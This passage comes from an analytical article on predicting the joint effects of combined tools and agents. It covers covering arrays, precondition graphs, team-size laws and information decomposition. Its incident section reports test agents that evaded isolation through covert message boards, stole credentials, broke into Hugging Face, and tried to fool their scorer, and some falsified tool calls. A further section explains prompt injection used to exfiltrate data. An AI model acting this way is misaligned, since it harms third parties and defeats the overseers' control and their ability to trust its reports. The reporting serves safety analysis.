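All ten tools are off in the first configuration, which covers "both off" for all 45 pairs. Each tool is on in three of the other five configurations, and no two tools have the same three. Any two groups of three chosen from five overlap, so every pair of tools is on together at least once. Because the groups also differ, each tool in a pair is on at least once while the other is off. There are exactly ten ways to choose three from five, and an eleventh tool would need a seventh configuration.

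The method works only if faults depend on a few settings at a time. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined failures in several kinds of software. One or two conditions were enough to trigger most of these failures, and none needed more than six.

Suppose that only configuration 4 crashes, and that it crashes because two tools are on together, perhaps because both write to the same file. Any pair that was also on together in another configuration can be ruled out. That leaves three pairs (tools 1 and 10, 4 and 8, and 5 and 7), and three more tests would identify which one causes the crash. With agents, a fault may appear in only a fifth of runs, in which case a single trial has a 20% chance of catching it and ten trials have an 89% chance.

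Six configurations are far too few to estimate what each tool contributes, because they give the developer six scores for 56 unknowns (a baseline, ten separate gains and 45 pair interactions). If configuration 2 scores ten points more than configuration 3, the reason could be tools 4, 5 and 6, the absence of tools 7, 8 and 9, or some interaction. A crash is easier to find because a single occurrence reveals it. The tests can still miss crashes, though, because 30 of the 120 groups of three tools never run with all three on, and the full set of ten never runs at all.

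### Which tools can feed which

Researchers in AI planning describe an action by its *preconditions*, which must be true before it can happen, and its *effects*, which are true afterwards. Tools can be described the same way. In the question about Danish wind power, the search engine needs a query and produces figures with their sources. The interpreter needs figures and a program, and produces a percentage. The checker needs a draft answer and sources, and produces an approval or a list of faults.

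A developer can draw an arrow from one tool to another whenever an effect of the first meets a precondition of the second. Here, arrows run from search to both the interpreter and the checker. To find what the whole set could achieve, the developer starts with what the user supplies, adds the effects of every tool whose preconditions hold, and repeats this until nothing new appears. Each round must add at least one item from the list, so the number of rounds can't exceed the number of items, however many subsets of the tools exist.

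Deleting a tool from the graph and repeating the process shows whether the goal depends on that tool. If web search and file search both supply the figures, the goal can still be reached when one of them is deleted, so the two tools are substitutes for each other in reaching that goal. If only one of them supplies the figures, the goal depends on it.

However, an arrow means only that a connection is possible. The search engine may return the wrong year's population, or so much text that the model overlooks the right figure. A developer still needs scores to know how often the chain succeeds. The graph is only as complete as its list of effects, and that list is hard to write for a code interpreter because a program can also read files or send requests over a network.

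### A regression on 260 agent systems

Kim and colleagues tried to predict scores from measurable properties of the model, the task and the way agents work together. In the revised version of their study, they tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in five architectures, on six benchmarks. One model was withdrawn before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 configurations.

The simplest architecture is a single agent. In an *independent* team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A *centralized* team has an orchestrator that assigns work and reviews the results. Agents in a *decentralized* team discuss the task over several rounds. A *hybrid* team has both an orchestrator and some direct discussion between agents.

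The effect of using a team varied enormously between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
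| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The team figures are changes relative to the single agent's score. Centralized teams raised the finance score from 34.9% to 63.1%, and independent teams lowered the PlanCraft score from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all results, teams made almost no difference on average (−0.3%).

The trajectories suggest why. In finance, one agent could read company filings while another read the news and a third examined operations. In PlanCraft, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

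Kim and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same and say they matched the computing budgets, but the match seems loose. The settings they list allow a single agent 10 iterations and a centralized team up to 45 (three agents, five rounds, three iterations per round). Their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens also imply that centralized teams used about three times as many tokens as single agents. The extra computation makes the teams' losses more convincing, but it may also explain part of their gain in finance.

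Their most quoted figures, which need similar care, are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These are *trace-level* estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the logs. The first figure can't mean 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agent already failed 53% of the tasks. Independent teams failed 63%, or 1.18 times as many, and centralized teams failed 54%. It is also odd that independent teams have the highest amplification figure, because the study recorded no coordination failures in them.

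**What the regression contains.** The model has 20 parameters. Its inputs are a general score for the language model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score on the task, and five measures of coordination, such as the number of messages per turn and the overlap between agents' work. It also includes nine interactions. The terms that matter most for deciding whether to add agents are

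0.040 × agents − 0.236 × (single-agent score × agents),

where "agents" is the logarithm of one plus their number, and every quantity is in standard deviations from its average. Adding agents stops helping where the two terms cancel, at 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above the average single-agent score. Kim and colleagues convert this to a success rate of about 45%. If one agent already does better than that, they expect a team to do worse.

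The threshold is a reasonable but uncertain first guess. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the break-even point could be much higher or lower. There are also exceptions, such as decentralized teams that did better than a single agent that scored 62.9% in Workbench, and centralized teams that did worse than a single agent that scored 34.4% in Terminal-Bench.

The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, and results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When Kim and colleagues allowed for this, the p-value of the interaction between the single-agent score and the number of agents rose from 0.004 to 0.105. They still call saturation their most robust finding, because the coefficient of the single-agent score remains significant. But that coefficient is positive, so it shows that teams do better on tasks that a single agent also does well, not that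 teams add less on those tasks.

To test how well the model predicts, Kim and colleagues divided the configurations into five groups, fitted the regression to four and predicted the fifth. The *cross-validated R²* was 0.373, so the squared errors were 37.3% smaller than if every prediction had been the average score. A simpler model with four parameters, based on the language model's ability and the numbers of tools and agents, reached 0.360. The full model's 16 extra parameters raised R² by 0.013, which is small compared with the standard deviation of R² across the five groups, 0.170.

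One problem is that each coordination measure is constant within an architecture. Every centralized team gets the same message density and overlap, whatever the task or model. Five architectures allow only four independent comparisons, so the data cannot separate the effects of five coordination measures and the number of agents. The measures mostly just identify the architecture, so a developer could not use these coefficients to predict what would happen if a centralized team sent fewer messages.

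An earlier version of the study covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks and reported an R² of 0.513. The fit weakened after two more benchmarks were added, as one would expect if the formula had partly adapted to the original four. The earlier version also reported an R² of 0.89 for benchmarks left out of the fit. This was surprising, since unfamiliar tasks should be harder to predict than familiar ones. The revised version gives no such figure and describes prediction across different kinds of task as a challenge.

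Although its numerical predictions were wrong, the model picked the best of the five architectures for 87% of held-out configurations in both versions. Random choice would be right for 20%, and a model based only on ability was right for 54%.

A model can rank architectures well even if the scores it predicts are inaccurate. Suppose it predicts 50%, 70% and 65% for three architectures that actually score 35%, 63% and 60%. Every prediction is too high, by up to 15 points, but the order is right. Errors that affect a whole benchmark, such as underestimating how hard its questions are, lower R² but cancel out when a developer compares architectures on that benchmark.

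This also shows that the 87% depends on the held-out configurations coming from benchmarks that the model had already seen with other architectures and language models. The model could therefore learn that centralized teams do best on finance questions and a single agent does best on PlanCraft. A developer could learn the same from a table of the best architecture for each benchmark, but Kim and colleagues do not compare their model with such a table.

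They did try the formula on three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, all on BrowseComp-Plus. Here the scores were better than the ranking. Predictions were off by 7.7 points on average, which sounds respectable, although a flat guess of 42% for all fifteen results would have been off by only 4.6. (Nobody could have known that figure in advance.) The formula recommended the hybrid architecture for all three models, and it was not the best for any of them:

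| Architecture | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro | Gemini 3.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Centralized | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
| Decentralized | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Independent | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The formula gave all three models the same predictions because they have the same general ability score. But the best team scored only 3 points higher than a single agent with GPT-5.2, and 14 points higher with Gemini. Following the recommendation would have led to scores 6 to 9 points below those of the best architecture, though differences that small could partly be chance. This is a small test, with three models and one benchmark, but it is the one that most resembles a developer's problem when a new model comes out.

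### How many agents a team is worth

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) addresses the narrower problem of how much a team gains from more copies of the same model. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, whose studies of human labour showed that each person contributes less as a group grows.

Survey statisticians have long used a formula for samples whose members resemble each other. If N agents all agree with each other to the same degree, measured by a correlation ρ, they are worth

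N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8. Bertalanič and Fortuna add an assumption about how the correlation changes with the size of the team, ρ = cN^(−β), which leaves two numbers to estimate.

The first, c, sets the overall level of agreement, and the second, β, sets how quickly agreement falls as the team grows. If β is zero, agreement stays the same and the effective size cannot exceed 1/c. With c = 0.5, for example, even a thousand agents have an effective size below two. If β is between zero and one, the effective size keeps growing, but slowly. For a large team with β = 0.25, doubling the effective size takes about 16 times as many agents. The effective size grows in proportion to the number of agents only if β reaches one.

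In the pilot, a developer runs teams of two, three and five agents on at least 200 tasks and records every agent's final answer. For each task, the developer calculates the *entropy* of the answers, H, which is zero if they are all the same and rises as they spread out. The effective number of answers is 2^H. If three of five agents answer A and two answer B, H is 0.97 bits and the team counts as 1.96 agents. For each team size, the developer averages the effective number over the tasks and divides it by the number of agents, then finds the c and β that best fit the three results.

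Bertalanič and Fortuna tried this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on GSM-Hard, a set of 1,017 arithmetic word problems. Each agent answered alone, then revised its answer twice after reading everyone else's. The fit gave c = 0.57 and β = 0.014, which is practically zero. With these values, two agents are worth 1.28, three are worth 1.41, five are worth 1.55 and thirty are worth 1.79. A prediction for thirty agents from the small teams alone was 1.72, and the measured value was 1.79. (Their written example lists efficiencies for the small teams of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65, which don't match these parameters. The formula gives 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31, so a developer who wants to check their own code should not use that example.)

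Across three tasks and three ways of revising answers, predictions for teams of 7 to 30 agents had an average error of 5.5% for Qwen, 5.8% for Ministral-8B and 11.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Two common growth curves did much worse, with errors of 32% to 41% for a power law and 69% to 73% for a logistic curve. This is good evidence that a small pilot can predict results for a large team of the same model. The second parameter, β, contributes less than the paper's emphasis suggests, since fixing it at zero raised the errors only to 8.3%, 6.6% and 14.1%. β matters mainly when agents do not read each other's answers.

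Bertalanič and Fortuna also report that the formula fits nearly all of their 44 combinations of model, task and condition with an R² above 0.99. This fit is less impressive than the predictions, because the quantity being fitted is the effective size divided by N. If the effective size stays between one and two, this ratio must fall steeply as N grows, and any formula that also divides by N will follow the curve closely.

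**Where agreement comes from.** Bertalanič and Fortuna derive the constant level of agreement from a simple model of conformity. Suppose an agent outside the majority reads k colleagues' answers in each of τ rounds, and each colleague who holds the majority answer has the same chance, α, of persuading it. If agreement starts at ρ₀ and is already high, it becomes approximately

1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^(kτ).

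The effect depends only on the number of colleagues multiplied by the number of rounds, so reading two colleagues for three rounds should have the same effect as reading one colleague for six. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, these arrangements with a product of six gave agreement between 0.56 and 0.61. The rule was less accurate when all the reading happened in a single round, with differences of up to 0.13 on multiple-choice questions. A developer could use the rule to avoid testing every combination of colleagues and rounds, as long as there are at least two rounds.

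### Diversity is not accuracy

The law predicts how varied the answers will be. Users usually care more about how many are right, and that number does not always rise with variety.

On GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran teams in which each agent reread only its own answer. Thirty such agents were worth 6.1, more than three times as many as after a debate. But they answered only slightly more problems correctly, 28.2% compared with 26.4% for the debating team and 10.0% for a single agent. Most of the improvement apparently came from giving agents a second attempt, since simple voting without revision did not improve as the team grew. A placebo test supports this interpretation. When agents received other agents' answers to unrelated problems, their answers varied about as much as when they reread their own.

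The entropy measure partly explains the gap between diversity and accuracy, because it counts different answers whether they are right or wrong. If thirty agents independently solve a problem, they all give the same answer and count as one agent, but if they give thirty different wrong answers, they count as thirty. A very accurate model will therefore have a low effective team size even if its agents work independently. Qwen3-8B, which reasons before it answers, solved 87% of a set of difficult multiple-choice questions alone, and five debating copies had an effective team size of 1.02. That could be because the copies shared all their mistakes or because they made few.

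For multiple-choice questions, Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest using the effective size in a standard formula for majority votes. This predicted the accuracy of teams made up of copies of one model to within 2 points, but those teams' accuracy hardly changed with size anyway.

**Mixed teams.** A developer might combine different models to avoid shared mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna built teams from equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents. Mixing models lowered c on every task, including a drop from 0.85 to 0.54 on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Hard. They conclude that, of the interventions they tested, only using different models raises the ceiling.

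The mixed team did not consistently give better answers than the Qwen team. On MMLU-Hard, thirty mixed agents scored 44.5%, while thirty Qwen agents scored 57.9% and a single Qwen agent scored 55.5%. The mixed team did better than the Qwen team on GSM-Hard (32.0% against 26.4%) and slightly worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (30.3% against 31.8%). The mixed teams answered smaller sets of about 200 questions, but sampling error does not explain the 11-point gap between the mixed team and the single Qwen agent on MMLU-Hard.

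A majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, with unrelated errors, the vote is right only 79% of the time, because the two weaker models sometimes outvote the stronger one when it is right. A vote therefore needs models of similar ability, even when their errors are unrelated.

Kim and colleagues saw something similar on BrowseComp-Plus. All seven centralized teams that mixed models did worse than a centralized team made only of the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average. Six decentralized mixtures did 2.0 points better on average, which is too little to be sure of with about 100 questions. A weaker Claude orchestrator with stronger Claude subagents scored 42%, which looks like a success against the 32% baseline used in one part of the paper but not against the 43% used in another.

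The law is also less reliable for mixed teams. Its average error for them was 27.4%, about five times as large as for Qwen alone, and that average comes from only three tests. A pilot with one mixed team is therefore weak evidence about a much larger one.

### Small models as standard parts

Engineers can predict how an electronic circuit will behave because each transistor comes with a datasheet. *Cognitive Cells* (Ferreira, 2026) proposes treating small language models the same way. A *cognitive cell* is a model whose weights, instructions, memory limit and message format stay fixed throughout a study. Only the number of cells and the connections between them vary, so any change in performance comes from the arrangement.

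The datasheet has six entries: the cell's success rate, the variety of its answers, the correlation between its copies' errors, how reliably it uses a fact that it receives, how easily other cells persuade it, and how much it can hold in memory. Ferreira measured two cells, based on Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters. On arithmetic, a single copy of the larger one was right more often (43% against 37%), but its copies' errors were much more correlated (0.92 against 0.58), so it gains less from voting.

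For a majority vote, Ferreira uses the same effective team size as Bertalanič and Fortuna, but with a correlation based on whether answers are right instead of whether they match. If each cell is right with probability p, the predicted accuracy is

Φ(√N_eff × (2p − 1) / (2√(p(1 − p)))),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. When p is below one half, adding cells should make the vote worse.

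The experiment varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.3 lowered the error correlation from 0.82 to 0.37, and adding cells kept helping for longer, as the formula predicts. But the formula underestimated the accuracy of the vote. At the highest temperature, each cell was right 47% of the time, and the formula gives about 46% for a large team, but the actual vote reached 63%. The cells made many different mistakes, so the correct answer could win with less than half of the votes. The formula assumes that all wrong answers are the same, so it underestimates accuracy on questions with many possible answers.

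The law for this vote is the only one of Ferreira's composition laws that has been tested. The proposed law for cells in series, the familiar product of their success rates, is untested, as are two others, for tasks that divide into parts and for groups that seek a consensus. Ferreira also compared voting with three ways for cells to communicate, using the same number of tokens for each. Debate, a shared notebook and a chain of revisions each solved 50% of 60 arithmetic problems, while voting solved 52%. The interval for the difference runs from communication doing 10 points worse than voting to 7 points better, which doesn't rule out a modest benefit from communication.

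### When the library grows

The predictions so far assume that the model will find the right tool, but that assumption becomes less safe as the number of tools grows. Li (2026) studied agents that choose from a library of skills in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*. Selection accuracy stayed stable up to a certain library size and then fell sharply. Similarity between skills appeared to cause much of the drop, more than the number of skills alone did.

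A small pilot in which an agent chooses correctly from 5, 10 and 20 skills gives little indication of where its accuracy will fall sharply. Testing every pair of skills would not help much either, since an agent may easily tell two skills apart on their own but struggle to find the right one among dozens of near-duplicates. The developer has to test selection from a library of the intended size, including the skills that are easiest to confuse.

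### Scores and new abilities

A developer's choice of method depends on what the prediction is for. A covering array is enough to look for faults that a few tools cause together, if someone can recognise a fault when it occurs. The effective-team-size law is a sensible guide for many copies of one model that revise their answers in the same way as in the pilot. It can show when more copies will add little variety, but the developer needs a separate test to find out whether the answers will improve. Kim and colleagues' regression is most credible for choosing among the five architectures on tasks like the ones they used. For a new model or an unfamiliar kind of task, running the two or three most plausible architectures seems safer than relying on the regression.

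The statistical methods predict scores on tasks whose difficulty is already known, but they are little help in predicting whether a combination will be able to do something entirely new. In Ferreira's voting formula, cells that never solve a task alone will never solve it together, however many there are. The additive fit to 32 prompt configurations and estimates of compute-equivalent gain have the same limitation, because both extrapolate from measured scores. If search and the interpreter each score zero alone, we can't tell from those scores whether the pair would complete the task.

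Ferreira suggests testing for such abilities with a question whose clues are spread over documents that together exceed any one cell's memory. Neither a single cell nor a vote among cells can answer it, so if a group of communicating cells succeeds, the ability must come from the communication. To predict whether a group will succeed, Ferreira proposes measuring how many facts a single cell can pass on correctly at once. The smaller cell's success rate fell below 50% at about three facts, while the larger cell's was still above 50% at ten.

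The prediction was half right. Groups of the smaller cell failed once the question needed more than about three clues. Groups of the larger cell were predicted to go much further, but they did not clearly succeed either, because their running answer drifted as messages accumulated. Passing on facts seems to be necessary but not sufficient for the joint ability. A measurement like this can help rule out an ability, which is useful for safety, but it can't yet predict when one will appear.

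The graph of preconditions and effects does better on this question. It shows that the interpreter needs figures and that search supplies them, so it marks the pair as able to complete the task even if both tools score zero alone. It gives no success rate, but an evaluator can use it to choose which of the 1,024 configurations to run first. An evaluator concerned about a dangerous outcome could also work backwards from that outcome and list the tools that would supply each missing step.

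## Joint effects seen in real incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from one another, but hundreds of them worked together. This is probably the best-documented case of an unplanned combination of agents causing harm.

Investigators can rarely rerun an incident with one part removed, so they usually have to work out from the records whether the harm would have happened without that part.

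### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 computer security tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with no direct internet access, but they could all install software from one shared service. Some of them discovered that they could also use the service to leave each other messages.

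OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. An outside investigation appeared on the same day, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI, which gave them a copy of the message board and about 1,300 trajectories. The two reports give this sequence of events:

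| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | During training, agents begin to leave notes for each other in the shared service. |
| June 27 | A security alert leads OpenAI's staff to a message board in an ExploitGym run. They let the run continue. |
| July 5–6 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the service. They replace it, which erases the board. |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI restarts the tests, and agents create new message boards. |
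| July 10 | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face login credentials and posts them on the main board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a security incident. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19 | An alert reports unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. |
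| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |

About 1,200 agents used the main board between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

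Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several earlier warnings. Its staff had repaired the weakness they found in early July, but the leaders responsible for incident response didn't realise how important the communication between agents was. When the tests resumed, the agents still shared a service, and many still had tasks they couldn't complete. They started communicating again after about a day.

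### What was joint about the attack

OpenAI blames the incident on a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that rarely gave up, and messages that drew other agents away from their assignments. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also used the board more often. These two patterns are hard to separate because an agent that solves its task can stop early, leaving it less time to discover the board.

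Sharing discoveries can make an unlikely attack much more likely. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one. If 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that any of them makes all three is about 1 in 830,000. If they share what they find, only one agent has to make each discovery. The chance that at least one does is 70% for each discovery and 34% for all three.

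The work in the real attack was less evenly divided. One agent found the credentials on July 10 and, the next morning, discovered the first way to read files from Hugging Face's servers. A different agent was the first to run commands there. A single persistent agent might have got quite far by itself. But the agent that found the credentials had apparently gone looking for them because of a request on the board, and hundreds of others were using its method of reading files within hours.

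The clearest joint effect was a smaller one. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could not watch the automatic scorer and then use what it learned. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the board, then submitted. One of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer. A lone agent could not have benefited from this, however capable it was, because its run would already have ended, so tests of one agent at a time would not have revealed the technique.

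An agent with a large budget coordinated much of this work by assigning tasks to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received tasks from it, directly or through other agents.

Even so, the message board may have made the agents worse at their original goal, which was to pass the test. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) notes that within four hours they had found a way to cheat by calculating the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the calculated flag. Instead, agents warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the check they expected.

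The same board could therefore have caused interference if we measure the benchmark score, and synergy if we measure damage to Hugging Face. Both are uncertain, because a lone agent that had read the paper might have made the same mistake, and Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### Why the agents attacked

Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents in the attack were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Early accounts instead described the attack as a search for answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also says the agents tried to find solutions.

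To investigate this, they used AI agents to label the written reasoning of 100 attackers that had joined during the busiest hour. The labelling agents marked 97 attackers as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' trajectories. When they had to choose a main motive, the labelling agents chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or trajectories for about 30%.

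The two explanations overlap, since most agents had both interests. But Wijk and colleagues' explanation makes more sense for agents that had already concluded that their tasks were impossible. It also helps explain why agents with different tasks cooperated, since a stolen solution would help only the agents with that task, while a way to trick the scorer could help them all. Still, the investigators had little time to check the labels, which came from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

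Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and at least one decided not to take part because it considered the activity malicious. The attack still went ahead. In a group that shares its discoveries, one agent's refusal makes little difference if another posts the stolen credentials.

### Three kinds of access in one assistant

A combination of tools can also make a single assistant dangerous. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that an attacker may be able to steal a user's data if an assistant can access private data, read content that the attacker can control, and send information out.

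A language model receives both the user's instructions and the contents of web pages as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from other text. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in a web page or an email, which is called *prompt injection*. If the assistant follows them, it may collect the user's private files and send them to the attacker.

This kind of theft requires all three types of access. The attacker steals the private data, uses the untrusted content to give the assistant instructions, and receives the data through the assistant's way of sending information out. If a successful theft counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the three-way interaction is 1, while each separate effect and each two-way interaction is 0.

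A covering array for pairs could miss the problem because it needs only four configurations, and none of them would allow the theft. One configuration has none of the three kinds of access, and each of the others has a different pair.

However, a developer can predict this hazard by listing what each tool does. The Hugging Face attack would have been much harder to predict. The list has to cover the kinds of access each tool provides, because the number of tools is a poor predictor of the hazard. A web browser can read pages written by strangers and send information out, so adding one to an assistant that can open private files gives the assistant all three kinds of access. An email account can provide all three on its own.

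Willison describes a 2025 demonstration in which the security company PromptArmor tested Antigravity, Google's programming tool. The tool's Gemini model could read the code and credentials in a user's workspace, and it consulted a web page that contained hidden instructions. The model followed them, gathering the sensitive material and using a browser subagent to send it to a malicious site. The demonstration shows that the leak was possible, but is not evidence that an attacker ever used it against a real customer.

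### The Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta proposed a design rule for this problem in *Agents Rule of Two*. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, or it can change things or communicate externally. The last property is broader than Willison's because it also covers actions such as deleting files. If a task needs all three, the agent should be supervised, for example by having a person approve its actions.

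The rule is easy to check before anyone builds the system, and it removes the combination without requiring the model to recognise every attack. However, many useful assistants need all three properties. An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers, look things up in private files and send replies. A person could approve each reply, but may stop reading carefully after approving a hundred harmless ones.

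Two properties can also be enough to cause harm. An agent that can read untrusted pages and delete files might follow an instruction hidden in a page to delete those files, even if it has no access to anything private.

Developers also have to decide what counts as one agent and one session. Suppose one agent reads web pages, a second searches private files and a third sends messages. Each has only one of the properties, but if they pass text to each other, the system has all three. Saved notes can connect separate sessions in the same way. The rule is safer if developers apply it to the whole chain of agents, including any saved notes.

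Even then, the rule covers only the access that developers know about. OpenAI had not given its test agents Hugging Face's private data or direct access to the internet, but the agents obtained both during the run. Developers therefore also need to know whether the limits on access still hold while the system is running.

### Related incidents

On July 19, a few days after the attack, a second group of OpenAI's agents, running on a different internal model in a separate evaluation, found credential material that the first group had left in the shared service. They used it to regain administrator access, so the two groups' work combined even though they didn't run at the same time. The second group may not have needed this help, because other agents had found a different route into OpenAI's systems on the same day.

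Agents from other companies have also improvised message boards, according to Wijk and colleagues. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents have escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. An escape by one agent may depend on a combination of tools, but it is not evidence of a joint effect between agents. To classify such an escape, investigators would need to know which tools the agent used and whether it could have succeeded without any one of them.

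Public lists are a poor measure of how often data theft happens. By September 2026, Willison had tagged 30 posts on his website with the name of the three-way hazard, but these include commentary on new products as well as reports of security failures.

### What incident reports cannot show

Nobody has repeated the July test without the message board, so we can't tell how much the board added to the attack. A better test would use a sealed copy of the environment and run all four combinations of the board open or closed and the impossible tasks included or removed. It would have to be large, because only a small minority of the original agents used the board. Outside researchers can't run it with the main model, because OpenAI has deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

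OpenAI later ran preliminary experiments with ExploitGym using the scaffold and instructions from its products. In some cases, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that the test configuration contributed a great deal to the incident. But the scaffold and instructions changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. It also doesn't show what would have happened with fewer agents or no communication.

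The trajectories cannot fill this gap, because OpenAI selected nearly all of them by searching for agents that had used the main board. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active there joined the attack, but the trajectories do not show what similar agents did without the board. The agents that found the board may also have been the ones most inclined to explore.

Agents had also falsified some of the tool calls in about 7% of the trajectories, although the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the material, and one of them initially missed a large amount of data. These weaknesses cast more doubt on claims about what the agents wanted than on the main sequence of events, which several kinds of record support.

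Incident reports are also a biased sample. The public learned about the July attack because it damaged another company, but agents that exchange messages without harming anyone may never attract attention. The reports therefore can't show how often communication between agents leads to harm, because that would require counting the harmless cases too.

Finally, the developer often holds the records and decides who can see them. OpenAI limited the investigators' questions to the period from June 26 to July 13, which excluded the first message boards in May and the events of July 19. It could also remove non-public information from the outside report, and it allowed the investigators to publish only thirty direct excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that the removals did not affect their conclusions, except where noted. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage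 companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their decisions about the text. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. METR has asked AI companies to log incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Better logs would make the reports less selective but would not supply the missing comparison.

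## Measuring whether a group behaves as more than its members

When investigators can't rerun an incident, they can still use its logs, which record what each agent did at every step. *Information decomposition* is a statistical method that can use these logs to test whether several agents together predict something that no single agent predicts. Researchers who use this method also call the result synergy, but they mean an amount of information rather than a joint score above the expected one, and a system can have either kind of synergy without the other.

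### Splitting what two sources tell

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. For a source X and an outcome Y,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

where H(Y) is the entropy of the outcome and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. A perfect record of a coin flip provides one bit about it, and an unrelated coin provides none.

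Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to split the information that two sources provide about an outcome into three kinds. *Unique* information is available from only one of the sources, *redundant* information from either, and *synergistic* information only from both together.

Suppose a light is on when two coins show different faces and off when they match, a rule logicians call *exclusive-or*. Someone who sees one coin learns nothing about the light, because the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Someone who sees both coins knows whether the light is on. Each coin alone provides zero bits and the pair provides one, so all of the information is synergistic. Now suppose two agents correctly report the same coin flip. Either report provides the full bit and the other adds nothing, so all of the information is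 redundant.

If U₁ and U₂ are the unique parts, R the redundant part and S the synergistic part, then

I(X₁; Y) = U₁ + R,

I(X₂; Y) = U₂ + R,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = U₁ + U₂ + R + S.

These are three equations with four unknowns. Subtracting the first two from the third gives

S − R = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y).

The data therefore determine the difference between synergy and redundancy, but not the size of either. In the two examples, the difference is +1 and −1 respectively, and each has only one solution with no negative parts. Most other cases need an extra rule to determine the two sizes.

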